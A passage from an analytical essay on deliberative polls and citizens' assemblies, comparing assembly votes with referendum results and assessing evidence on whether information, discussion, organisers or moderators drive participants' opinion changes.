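The evidence from the gender equality assembly is harder to interpret. On average, members rated how much they had changed their minds at 5.8 out of 10, but their answers to most attitude questions hardly changed. Agreement that Ireland must address gender inequality to become a fairer society rose from 4.6 to 4.7 on a five-point scale. Agreement with "I consider myself to be a feminist" changed most, rising from 3.1 to 3.8, and interviews suggest that some members had been rethinking what the word meant.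 Because so many members were replaced, the averages also compare partly different people. Many members said they had become better informed and surer of what they already thought, which would explain why they felt a change that the attitude questions didn't measure.

### What a referendum can check

Let $V$ be the share of voters who back a proposal in a referendum. As before, $\bar{D}_S$ and $\bar{D}$ stand for support after deliberation in the sample and in the whole public. Governments often rewrite proposals before a vote, so let $\bar{D}^*$ be the informed public's support for the wording on the ballot paper. Then

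$$\bar{D}_S - V = \underbrace{(\bar{D}_S - \bar{D})}_{\text{sample gap}} + \underbrace{(\bar{D} - \bar{D}^*)}_{\text{wording gap}} + \underbrace{(\bar{D}^* - V)}_{\text{information gap}}$$

The information gap is the difference between what an informed public would decide and what those who voted decided. A mismatch can come from any of the three. A match doesn't show that all three are zero, because a lean in the sample can cancel out a lean among voters that comes from lack of information.

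| Body | Proposal | Support in the body | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian deliberative poll, 1999 | Republic with a president chosen by parliament | 73% | 45% (1999) |
| Danish deliberative poll, 2000 | Join the euro | 56% | 47% (2000) |
| British Columbia assembly, 2004 | New voting system | 95% | 58% (2005), 39% (2009) |
| Irish convention, 2012–14 | Same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% (2015) |
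| Irish convention, 2012–14 | Lower minimum age for presidents | 50% | 27% (2015) |
| Irish assembly, 2016–18 | End the constitutional abortion ban | 87% | 66% (2018) |
| Irish assembly, 2020–21 | Recognise families not based on marriage | Adopted | 32% (2024) |
| Irish assembly, 2020–21 | Replace the "woman in the home" clause | Adopted | 26% (2024) |

In every case with figures for both, support was lower among voters than in the assembly. One reason, which applies only to assemblies, is that they pass on only the proposals their members liked, so a proposal that did well partly because of who happened to be taking part is more likely to reach the voters.

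### Ireland's two famous matches

The Irish Convention on the Constitution had 100 members, a third of them politicians. In 2013, 79 percent of members backed same-sex marriage, and in 2015 voters approved the constitutional change with 62 percent of the vote, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). On the same day, 73.1 percent of voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which the Convention had supported by only 50 percent to 47. The proposal with more support in the Convention therefore also had more support among voters.

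In April 2017, 87.3 percent of members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted against keeping the abortion ban as it stood, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason up to 12 weeks. The Irish Times' *The Citizens' Assembly* recounts that opponents complained that the sample was too small and that eleven counties had no members. The law professor William Binchy called the assembly "useless" as a guide to public opinion. Thirteen months after the assembly's vote, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

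The referendum mostly confirmed a majority that existed before the assembly had finished, so it does not show that the assembly was right and its critics were wrong. While the assembly was still meeting, the telephone survey found 62 percent for repeal among people who took a side, and thirteen later polls averaged 65 percent. The survey came much closer to the referendum result than the assembly's 87 percent did. The assembly's vote for a 12-week limit was more surprising. Voters never faced that limit as a separate question, although a parliamentary committee had drawn up possible legislation along the assembly's lines before the referendum.

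The referendum was also not an independent check, because the assembly's recommendations helped to bring it about and shape the question. Farrell and colleagues cite survey evidence that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes. They suggest that the assembly may have influenced the better-informed part of the public, but people who followed it closely may already have been in favour.

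### The rejections of 2024

In the gender equality case, the government changed the question. The assembly had asked for constitutional protection of the family that was "not limited to the marital family". It also wanted to replace a clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community. A committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, published wording for both changes in its *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy* (2022).

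The government wrote its own version. The family amendment covered families founded on marriage or "on other durable relationships" (The Conversation, *Irish families have changed*), but left that phrase undefined. The care amendment recognised only the care that family members give one another, and the state would only "strive" to support it. On 8 March 2024, 67.7 percent of voters rejected the family amendment (VOA, 2024) and 73.9 percent rejected the care amendment, the highest No vote in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*). Turnout was 44.3 percent, compared with 64 percent for the abortion vote.

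The wording seems to explain only part of the No vote. In The Irish Times' *No voters have their say* (2024), one reader agreed with "the spirit of both amendments" but disliked the text of both. For its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), Ipsos B&A interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Among those who had voted No on care, 25 percent gave lack of clarity or information as a reason and another 12 percent objected to the wording. Even on the very generous assumption that all of them would have voted Yes to the assembly's text, the Yes vote would have risen from 26 to about 53 percent, only just enough to pass. Other No voters saw no need for change at all, so they disagreed with the assembly itself.

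Poor understanding of the issues was also a problem. Only 31 percent of No voters on either amendment rated their understanding at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 45 percent of Yes voters on family and 49 percent on care. But the survey found only 57 percent voting No on the family amendment, 11 points below the real figure, probably because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. Those who agreed to one may not have been typical, so we can't tell from the survey how much each cause contributed.

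### Australia, Denmark and British Columbia

The Australian case is a more direct test, because participants in the deliberative poll and voters faced the same proposal, which was to replace the Queen and her governor-general with a president chosen by parliament. In *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues describe a weekend in Canberra with 347 participants, two weeks before the referendum of 6 November 1999. Support among participants rose from 57 to 73 percent. Voters then rejected the proposal by 55 percent to 45.

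The gap between participants and the people who were interviewed but did not attend seems too small to explain this. Participants were 6 points more in favour at the outset, a difference that chance could have produced. Most of the movement came from people who wanted a republic but preferred to elect the president directly. Direct election was the first choice of 51.5 percent before the weekend and 20.5 percent after it, while first-choice support for the referendum proposal rose from 21 to 64 percent. Participants came to care more about having a president from outside politics, and to think that a direct election would produce a politician. Across five questions about the proposal and the existing system, the average share of correct answers rose from 39 to 70 percent, and the participants who knew most at the end had moved furthest towards Yes.

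Luskin and colleagues conclude that an informed electorate would have passed the proposal, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The evidence that voters lacked information is strong on matters of fact. Before the weekend, 59 percent of participants thought a republic would have to change its flag, and afterwards only 8 percent did. The evidence is weaker on predictions, such as whether a president would clash with the prime minister. Participants also moved towards the Yes campaign's view on these, but nobody could look up the answers. The government had also paid for a neutral document for every voter and for official Yes and No campaigns. Either this material failed to reach voters, or some of them heard the arguments and still distrusted a president picked by politicians. The paper doesn't compare the participants' shift with a control group's, so part of that shift might have happened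 anyway.

In Denmark, by contrast, voters rejected the euro by 53 percent to 47 after participants in a deliberative poll had favoured it. Hughes and Pollard report that support among participants rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent. Among those who took a side, support rose only from 55 to 57 percent, so the event mostly helped undecided people to choose. Since deliberation barely altered the balance, the mismatch with the vote is poor evidence that more information would have changed the result. The sample may have leaned towards Yes from the start, or opinion may have moved later in the campaign.

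British Columbia's assembly spent most of 2004 considering how the Canadian province should elect its legislature. It had a chair and 160 members, a man and a woman from each district plus two Indigenous members. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several representatives. In a May 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters agreed, but the proposal failed because the government required 60 percent. When the province voted again in 2009, with a ballot that asked people to choose between the proposed system and the existing one, only 39 percent supported the change. The assembly's recommendation was much closer to public opinion in the first referendum than in the second, which is a good reason not to treat any single referendum as the true answer.

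### Current criticism and the reply

Recruiters can make assemblies more representative by taking people's opinions into account when selecting members. Farrell and colleagues accept that recruiters for the abortion assembly should have done this as well as considering age, sex, class and region. Britain's Climate Assembly of 2020 recruited people partly by their attitudes to climate change, and an earlier British assembly on Brexit asked potential members how they had voted. This method makes the sample match the public on the opinions that recruiters ask about, but it can't correct for any differences between people who refuse to take part and people on the same side who accept.

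Farrell and colleagues also defend the 2016–18 assembly by arguing that its members heard conservative arguments from witnesses and from each other, and that the assembly reached the same conclusion as the public. Hearing those arguments makes the process fairer but doesn't correct the percentages, and the public already held the view that the assembly reached.

Much of the recent criticism is about what assemblies do for democracy, which has little bearing on measurement. Youngs (2026), in *Europe’s Tide of Citizen Assemblies*, notes that nearly all major European cities now have some kind of deliberative process, with supporters from the far left to the far right, but that the sense of democratic malaise has persisted or got worse. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, argues that assemblies are not a way to restore trust. A week earlier, on the same Swiss news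 site, Heimann (2026), in *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, argued that assemblies were not in crisis and that their most exciting phase was about to start.

But attempts to fix the political problem could make the measurement worse. Some theorists want assemblies to provoke argument among the wider public, so that more people deliberate for themselves. In *The Politicisation of Deliberative Mini‐Publics*, Lise Herman and Alice Moseley (2026) describe the benefits of opening assemblies up in this way and the risks, which include pressure on the members. They think careful design can reduce those risks. If it doesn't, members' votes will partly reflect the influence of the campaign around them, which an estimate of informed opinion is supposed to leave out.

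## What changes people's minds: the information, the discussion or the occasion?

A referendum can show whether voters end up agreeing with a mini-public, but not why its members changed their minds. Their shift in opinion is evidence about informed judgment only if it came from learning and weighing reasons. They might instead have warmed to the organisers or gone along with a confident speaker.

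Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that even if deliberation is attractive in theory and changes opinions in practice, governments should use more of it only if opinions change in the way the theory describes. He points out that people easily overlook this condition. If the real cause has no moral weight, the event at best wastes money, and if the cause is social power or conformity, it makes existing inequalities worse.

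Neblo turned the theory into predictions. After good discussion, a person's age, race and sex should predict their opinions less well than before, because people have taken in one another's perspectives. Racial hostility should also have less effect on opinions, and this should come about through hostile people moving towards everyone else, because a compromise with racism would not be an improvement. If participants influence one another through personal ties, respect should matter more than friendship. Neblo tested these ideas on people who already knew each other and found substantial but qualified support for several of them. Goyal and colleagues report that participants in five small groups influenced one another through respect, not friendship.

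A deliberative poll combines three possible causes of opinion change. The booklet and the experts supply information, the small groups supply discussion, and the occasion includes everything else, such as the invitation, the free trip, the attention and the outlook of the people in charge. Discussion is the hardest to classify, because someone at the table can offer a fact or an argument, or can make it uncomfortable to disagree. So even if researchers could show that discussion changed people's minds, they would still have to ask whether it did so through reasons or social pressure.

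### New Haven: the same weekend, two topics

In March 2002, 133 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing how much passenger service the regional airport should offer and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned the order of the topics. Eight small groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both topics. Participants answered the same survey questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

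When participants were surveyed after the first session, they had all received the same invitation, briefing materials on both topics and welcome dinner. The two halves differed only in which topic they had just discussed and questioned experts about, so comparing their answers isolates the combined effect of discussion and expert questioning.

The table shows average opinion on two scales from −1 to 1. On taxes, 1 means strong support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and strong opposition to each town keeping its own revenue. On the airport, 1 means strong support for expanding the service and strong opposition to ending it.

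| Topic | Order | Before | After first session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Taxes first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Taxes | Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport | Airport first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport | Taxes first | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On taxes, the people who discussed the topic first moved by 0.31. The others didn't move until their own session, after which they moved by 0.32. This is good evidence that the occasion didn't cause the change, at least for this topic. If the attention or the free dinner had been changing people's minds, it should have done so in both groups, whichever topic they discussed first. The booklet on its own doesn't seem to have done much either, since the airport-first groups had received it too.

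Unlike the session on taxes, the airport session had no clear effect. Support for expansion fell by 0.17 among people who had discussed it and by 0.09 among those who hadn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who discussed the airport in the afternoon barely changed their views then. Most of the change apparently came before the weekend, while people were reading the booklet and talking to friends and family. But the sample is small, and the data are consistent with an extra effect of the session anywhere from 0.11 in the opposite direction to 0.27 in the expected one. An effect of 0.27 would be nearly as large as the one on taxes.

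Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants initially answered 39 percent of the airport questions and 25 percent of the tax questions correctly. Scores on the tax questions rose by 40 points in one session in the groups that discussed taxes first, compared with 6 points in the other groups. These percentages are rough because the quiz had only two questions on each topic, but learning and opinion change occurred together.

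A deliberative poll changes opinions less when the issue is familiar. Farrar and colleagues note that years of public argument may already have brought people close to their informed opinions, or may have entrenched them in views far from those opinions.

The experiment also measured whether people came to see the options in the same way. There were four options on taxes, running from full local control to compulsory sharing. A set of rankings is "single-peaked" if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. When everybody's rankings fit one line, majority votes cannot go round in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Since real groups never fit perfectly, the researchers used

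$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings fit a single line. On taxes, $S$ rose from 0.47 to 0.78 after the first session in the groups that had discussed them, and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the others. A pleasant atmosphere could hardly have done that. People seem to have learned how the options relate to one another, although they may simply have picked up the order in which experts usually present them.

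Farrar and colleagues also point to the airport's higher starting score, 0.77 against 0.52 for taxes, as a sign that people had already thought about it. This is weak evidence, because the airport question had three options and the tax question had four. Four of the six rankings of three options fit any given line, compared with eight of the 24 rankings of four options. Random answers would therefore score about 0.67 on the airport and 0.33 on taxes. Relative to those baselines, the two topics started out about equally structured.

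Each session combined small-group discussion with a panel of experts, so the experiment shows that the sessions changed opinions on taxes but not whether the discussion or the panel caused the change.

### Tanzania: a film, or a film and two days of deliberation

Tanzania discovered natural gas off its southern coast in 2010, and a few years later the reserves were worth roughly fifteen times the country's GDP. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a trial to find out what voters would want to do with the money if they had thought about it carefully. They interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods. In 100 of those places, chosen at random, they showed seven in ten respondents a film of about 30 minutes on the arguments for and against different policies. Politicians from all three major parties had a say in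 the script.

All 702 people invited to the film watched it. The researchers then invited 401 of them, again chosen at random, to a two-day event with small groups and expert panels in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. The other 301 formed the information-only arm, which saw the film but had no discussion. Interviewers reached 93 percent of the original sample by phone weeks after the event.

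The table gives each arm's effect, in standard deviations, compared with people in places where nobody saw the film.

| Outcome | Film only | Film and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for extracting and exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
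| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

An effect of 0.27 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. The reported effects are averages over everyone invited, including the 31 who did not attend, so the effect on those who came was slightly larger, about 0.29 for exports. The film alone had no significant effect on any policy opinion. The effect of deliberation on support for transparency was only marginally significant.

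The figures above come from the working paper's main table, which doesn't always agree with its prose. In the prose, Sandefur and colleagues put the effect on social spending at about 0.3, more than twice the figure in the table. They write in the abstract that deliberation reinforced the public's wish to spend the money quickly, but the estimated effect on saving is practically zero. They also list greater support for limits on government borrowing, but answers to a separate question on borrowing overseas hardly changed. The published article, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, keeps both statements in its abstract. It also keeps the main conclusion, that deliberation produced the changes and information alone did not.

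### Two days with experts is also more information

That conclusion depends partly on another of these discrepancies. According to the table, people who deliberated gained more knowledge than people who watched the film (0.33 against 0.13), a difference too large to put down to chance. But in one passage of the working paper, Sandefur and colleagues describe the two gains as statistically indistinguishable. If they were, discussion would be the natural explanation for the deliberators' change of opinion.

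The results count against the idea that the event changed opinions more than the film only because it taught people more, but they don't rule it out. If opinions moved in proportion to what people learned, the film, which produced 39 percent of the event's gain in knowledge, should have produced 39 percent of its shifts in opinion, or about 0.10 towards exports and 0.11 against cash payments. The measured effects were almost zero, each about 1.7 standard errors short of the prediction.

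The quiz also misses most of what people could have learned. Its questions covered facts such as when and where companies had found the gas and roughly how much money it would bring in, which give people little reason to turn against cash payments. Hearing how such payments have worked elsewhere could change their minds, and participants had two days to ask experts about that. What they learned at the event was also fresher in their minds, because the film came before the event and interviewers phoned everybody afterwards.

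So the trial shows that the whole event changed people's minds, but a short film was not enough. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need another arm whose members travelled to Dar es Salaam and questioned the experts but did not discuss the issues in small groups. That arm would also control for the occasion, which for a villager included an expenses-paid trip to the country's largest city.

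Some results suggest that participants weren't just deferring to whoever spoke with most authority. Their preference for spending a windfall did not change, although the traditional economic advice is to save most of it. They also did not drift towards their moderators' opinions or their group's initial majority.

### Changing one's mind before the discussion starts

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes in a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue changed more while jurors were taking in information than during the formal discussion. They attribute this to "deliberation within", the arguing that people do in their own heads, and think that theorists have overrated talk.

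The order of events could also explain why the information seemed to matter more than the discussion. The jury got its information first, and people new to a subject have the most room to change their minds. If the discussion had come first, it might have seemed to cause the change. Niemeyer is much more favorable to groups in the later *How Deliberation Happens*, which endorses the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups. The two positions are compatible if people think in private because they expect a discussion.

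Europolis, a deliberative poll held near Brussels in May 2009, gives some support to the idea that people change their minds early. For three days, 348 citizens from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. They answered questions in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August, while a control group of 729 answered only in April and August. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) reports these averages on scales from 0 to 10.

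| Opinion | April | Arrival | End of event | August | Control group, April → August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 → 5.10 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 → 5.61 |
| Fight climate change even at a cost to the economy | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 → 5.80 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 → 7.62 |

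On all four questions, more than half of the change between April and the end of the event happened before participants arrived. They had received briefing materials in advance, and the trip to Brussels gave them a reason to read them. But nobody questioned the control group in May, so news coverage before that June's European elections may account for part of the early movement. On fighting climate change, the control group had moved 0.24 by August, about half as far as the participants.

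### Does learning predict who changes?

In Manchester, the participants who knew most at the end had changed their opinions the most. Sanders did not find the same link at Europolis. Improvement in a person's quiz score did not predict how their opinions changed, and neither did their final score, except in one case where the relationship was negative.

He also tested whether the shifts came from the kind of people who attend such events, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform to the small group, or hearing useful arguments. Weighting the participants to resemble the control group made little difference. Of the 72 effects he estimated for the remaining explanations, including knowledge, four were statistically significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Chance alone would have produced three or four significant results.

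These null results show less than they seem to, because every participant got much the same event and Sanders could only compare people within it. If a good briefing moved everybody by the same amount, none of his measures would detect the effect. His model also tests for change in a common direction, so it would miss learning that made some people more favourable to immigration and others less so.

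One study measured the quality of discussion only by participants' own ratings, because the project had money to code the recordings of just seven of the 25 groups. Its findings conflict with those of a later analysis of what people said in thirteen small groups at the same event. According to Goyal and colleagues, that analysis, which Gerber and others published in 2014, found that statements backed by reasons changed more opinions.

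Sanders suspects that the occasion itself changes minds. The organisers of these events tend to be liberal-minded academics, and he suggests that their outlook may affect participants even when the organisers try hard to be neutral. The best evidence for this is that participants became more favourable to the European Union, which was not one of the two topics. Their sense of being European rose from 7.11 to 7.53 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's barely changed. But participants had also spent three days with friendly people from all over the continent, which could explain these changes just as easily. The only previous EU-wide deliberative poll, on Turkish membership, presumably had similar organisers but did not have this strong side effect.

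### What people said in the room

The 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of the discussion itself. In their two polls with Meta, people's positions relative to one another changed only a little more among those who deliberated than in a control group that just answered the two surveys. For the typical question in the 2022 poll, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.25 among people who deliberated and 0.30 in the control group. The share of pairs who stay in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so two people picked at random kept their order about 62 percent of the time with deliberation and 65 percent without it. In the 2023 poll the figures were about 66 and 69 percent.

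To find out what explained the shifts, the researchers studied *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 online event with 617 participants, organised with 38 American colleges and universities. The language model GPT-4 rated 6,232 statements from the transcripts for novelty and justification, and GPT-4o classified each as supporting the proposal, opposing it or neutral. They then compared the average statement in each online room with the average change in opinion there.

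Groups that spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further towards it. Fully supportive rather than neutral statements were associated with a rise in support of 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The association was 0.47 points stronger for each extra point of justification on a five-point scale, but the novelty of the statements made no detectable difference. The association also held, at 1.2 points, among people who had said nothing about the proposal, which makes it less likely that speakers were only announcing a change of mind that had already happened.

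This finding gives the theory only limited support, because the rating for justification measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A vivid story about a cousin could therefore score higher than a tight argument with no examples. The study is also observational, and the event had no control group. It is evidence that people respond to speakers who give concrete examples, which is only part of weighing an argument on its merits.

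### Why the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is between Tanzania, where information alone changed no policy opinions, and the Australian jury, where opinions changed most during the information phase. One likely reason is that the Tanzanians received little information, only half an hour of film. Another is that the jurors knew they would have to discuss the issue with one another, whereas the Tanzanians in the information-only arm had no event to prepare for. People who expect to have to defend an opinion may listen more carefully, and if so, the jury's information phase did not test the effect of information alone.

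Familiarity with the topic might explain much of the rest. Few people had thought about revenue sharing in New Haven or gas policy in Tanzania, and in both cases opinions moved only once people attended the sessions. The New Haven airport, immigration and climate change were familiar topics, and much of the movement came before the event. The pattern rests on a handful of topics, and Farrar and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing their results. Balanced material gives newcomers reasons on both sides, and they may need questions and conversation to work out which ones matter. This could be why a booklet or film alone did not move them, though they had the most to learn.

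If the pattern holds, a deliberative poll's estimate on an unfamiliar issue is especially vulnerable to the choice of experts and the way organisers run the sessions, while on a familiar issue it is more vulnerable to what happens in the weeks at home. During those weeks, participants talk mostly to people who already agree with them, and nobody makes sure that they hear the other side.

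## Do briefing materials and moderators steer the result?

Before participants in a deliberative poll arrive, the organisers have chosen the question and its options, the briefing text, the experts and the moderators. A sponsor has often picked the subject and paid for the event. Any of these choices could shift the results of the second survey in one direction, and that shift would be part of $(\bar{D} - \bar{I})$, the error that a larger sample can't reduce.

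### What organisers choose, and the usual safeguards

| Choice | How it can tilt the result | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Nobody can support an option that isn't on the list | People from several sides agree the list |
| Briefing text | One side gets the better arguments, or more of them | An advisory group with opposed views vets the text |
| Experts | One side gets the better speaker | Every panel includes competing experts |
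| Moderators | They back an option, or call on some people more than others | Training in neutrality; random assignment to groups |
| Sponsor | It picks a subject, and may have a stake in the answer | Organisers name the funders |

The wording of an option can affect support for it even when the discussion is fair. In the Tanzanian trial, support for paying gas money directly to citizens was highest, both before and after the event, when the question described payments to the needy or individual savings accounts. Sandefur and colleagues settled the topics with a Tanzanian think tank through several rounds of discussion with experts and political leaders. They also publicly registered their outcome measures before the event, so that they couldn't decide afterwards which results to count.

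According to Participedia, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the briefing booklet for one poll on five policy areas. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names the main foundations that paid for its national poll on election reform. Moderators are trained not to share their own opinions, a standard part of the method that *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) traces to Fishkin's original design.

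An advisory group of opponents is much better at spotting unfairness to its own members than assumptions they all share, and it has no reason to add an option that none of them wants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab to Demonstrate Deliberative Polling Method* describes an event on online misinformation at the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit. The physicist Saul Perlmutter, who chaired the committee that wrote the briefing, says in the announcement that all policies against online misinformation need some kind of citizen oversight. That is a moderate view and doesn't show that the briefing was slanted, but he had taken a public position on its subject.

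Organisers have even less guidance when they choose experts. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland and noted how little guidance exists on using expert witnesses.

Critics on both the right and the left have accused organisers of rigging these events. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, suspected "a power grab by the articulate class" behind a proposal for a national day of deliberation, and thought its supporters really wanted different policies. In 2010 the left-leaning economist Dean Baker called a series of public forums on the U.S. federal budget a "propaganda exercise", pointing to the discussion materials and a prominent conservative funder.

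### Do the polls lean one way?

In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) quote both accusations and suggest a test. If organisers successfully push hidden agendas, or if the format itself favours one outlook, opinion should move in the same direction across many polls on different subjects.

The researchers took 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, on subjects including the economy, law and order, energy, and national sovereignty. These were the statements that Fishkin's centre listed on its website as showing a significant change in support. Two or three trained coders, who didn't know what the study was testing, rated each statement on five value scales. The researchers called the liberal–conservative scale "Zeitgeist" to keep the coders from applying their own ideas of what counts as liberal. They then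 correlated the ratings with the change in support, so that a statement that went from 36 to 51 percent scored +15.

In the table, a positive correlation means that support tended to rise for statements expressing the value and to fall for statements expressing its opposite. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the coders agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Value (and its opposite) | Correlation with opinion change | Coder agreement |
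|---|---|---|
| Liberal (conservative) | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cosmopolitan (nationalist) | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Sustainable use of resources | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Egalitarian (hierarchical) | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Collectivist (individualist) | 0.11 | 0.58 |

There was no sign of a lean to the left or right. But with 65 statements, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest lean could easily have gone undetected.

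Of the five shifts, only the one towards cosmopolitan views, meaning a tendency to see issues across national borders, reached the usual 5 percent significance level. The test counted only results in the predicted direction ($p = 0.04$), and the shift accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in opinion change. The egalitarian result is weaker ($p = 0.09$). Gastil and colleagues give the same $p$ for the collectivist result, but a correlation of 0.11 among 65 statements gives a $p$ of about 0.19, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

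The sample makes the results harder to trust. It leaves out statements on which opinion barely moved, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. Several statements also come from the same poll, with the same participants and booklet, so there are fewer than 65 independent observations. Gastil and colleagues say they were mainly trying to demonstrate a method and hoped somebody would repeat it on complete data.

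The test also can't show that any single poll's materials were unbiased. If one booklet tilted left on crime and another tilted right on taxes, the two would cancel out and the correlation would be zero. A researcher who wants to use one poll as a standard needs to know whether that poll's booklet was biased, and the average over many polls doesn't help much.

Gastil and colleagues then separated factual claims, such as that free trade creates jobs, from policy recommendations. Among the 25 factual claims, cosmopolitan and collectivist ones tended to gain support (correlations of 0.43 and 0.53). Liberal factual claims also tended to gain support (0.32), while liberal policy recommendations tended to lose it (−0.26), but neither of these liberal results was significant. The researchers chose this split after seeing their first results, and the groups are very small, so the pattern needs further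 research.

### Why a consistent direction would not settle it

If a much bigger study confirmed that deliberative polls make people more cosmopolitan, a critic would call this bias, and a defender would say that better-informed people simply are more cosmopolitan. The surveys measure only the total shift, which is $(\bar{I} - \bar{A})$ plus $(\bar{D} - \bar{I})$, where $\bar{A}$ is the public's average opinion today. If people become friendlier to trade because the poll corrects a mistaken idea of what trade does to jobs, the shift belongs in the first bracket, which is what the poll is trying to measure. If they become friendlier because the panel happened to consist of people who like trade, it belongs in the second. We would expect a consistent direction across polls in either case.

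Opinions moved most clearly on claims about the world, where people had something to learn. But experts and booklets also supply those claims, so this pattern doesn't help decide whether learning or steering caused the change.

Gastil and colleagues suggest that the event could also "prime" participants, even without learning or a slanted panel. Participants spend a weekend as equals, looking for what would be good for everybody, and this could bring egalitarian and collectivist considerations to the front of their minds just before they fill in the second questionnaire. Whether that is a distortion depends on what the ideal conditions are, which the data can't settle. Someone who thinks that citizens ought to judge public questions by the common good would call it an improvement.

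Knowing whose views participants move towards would be more informative. Sandefur and colleagues surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, mostly from government offices, universities, development banks and NGOs. They were less keen than ordinary citizens on selling the gas abroad and keener on using it for cheap energy at home. Deliberation made citizens more favourable to exports, which moved them away from the elite and towards the professional economists the researchers had consulted, who thought Tanzania would gain from exporting. On cash payments, which the elite opposed, citizens moved towards the elite. Participants weren't just absorbing officials' views, but the trial can't show whether the economists persuaded them with good arguments or because they were the ones on the stage.

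### Moderators who take sides

Moderators are easier to study than briefing booklets because each poll has many moderators and researchers can assign them at random. The three main experiments seem to disagree.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment in autumn 2007 with 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The class voted on its own writing and exam requirements, and the result was binding. Students first discussed each question for 15 minutes in one of 24 groups of four to six. A graduate student moderated each group and read out three short statements, at the beginning, middle and end. In some randomly chosen groups, the statements argued for one of the options, and the moderator nodded or shook their head as students spoke. In the others, the statements were neutral. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

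With a neutral moderator, 83 percent of students voted for three short papers and 17 percent for one short and one long paper. When the moderator argued for the less popular option, its share rose by about 20 points. On the exam question, 94 percent of students with a neutral moderator chose a midterm and a final, and that share fell by about 20 points when the moderator argued for the alternative.

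An earlier version, *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland 2010), combines the two votes and gives raw counts of students who changed their minds.

| The moderator | Students who changed their minds |
|---|---|
| Backed the student's original view | 0 of 58 |
| Stayed neutral | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Pushed towards a different view | 25 of 66 (38%) |

The effect is surprisingly large, given that the moderators had no power over anybody's grades and complained that the script had paralysed them. But it is less certain than the analysis suggests, because Spada and Vreeland treat the students as independent when whole groups got the same moderator and students in a group influence one another. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the argument that came with it, and being persuaded by a good argument is what deliberation is for.

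Moderators who keep their opinions to themselves may still affect the result through the speaking rules they enforce. The Yale researchers also gave some groups a strict rule that everyone must speak once before anyone speaks twice, for no more than a minute each time. On the writing question, this moved votes about 17 points towards the less popular option, whatever the moderator said. It had no clear effect on the exam question, where hardly anyone was in the minority. A speaking rule, which organisers would normally consider neutral, may have moved votes almost as much as an openly partisan moderator did.

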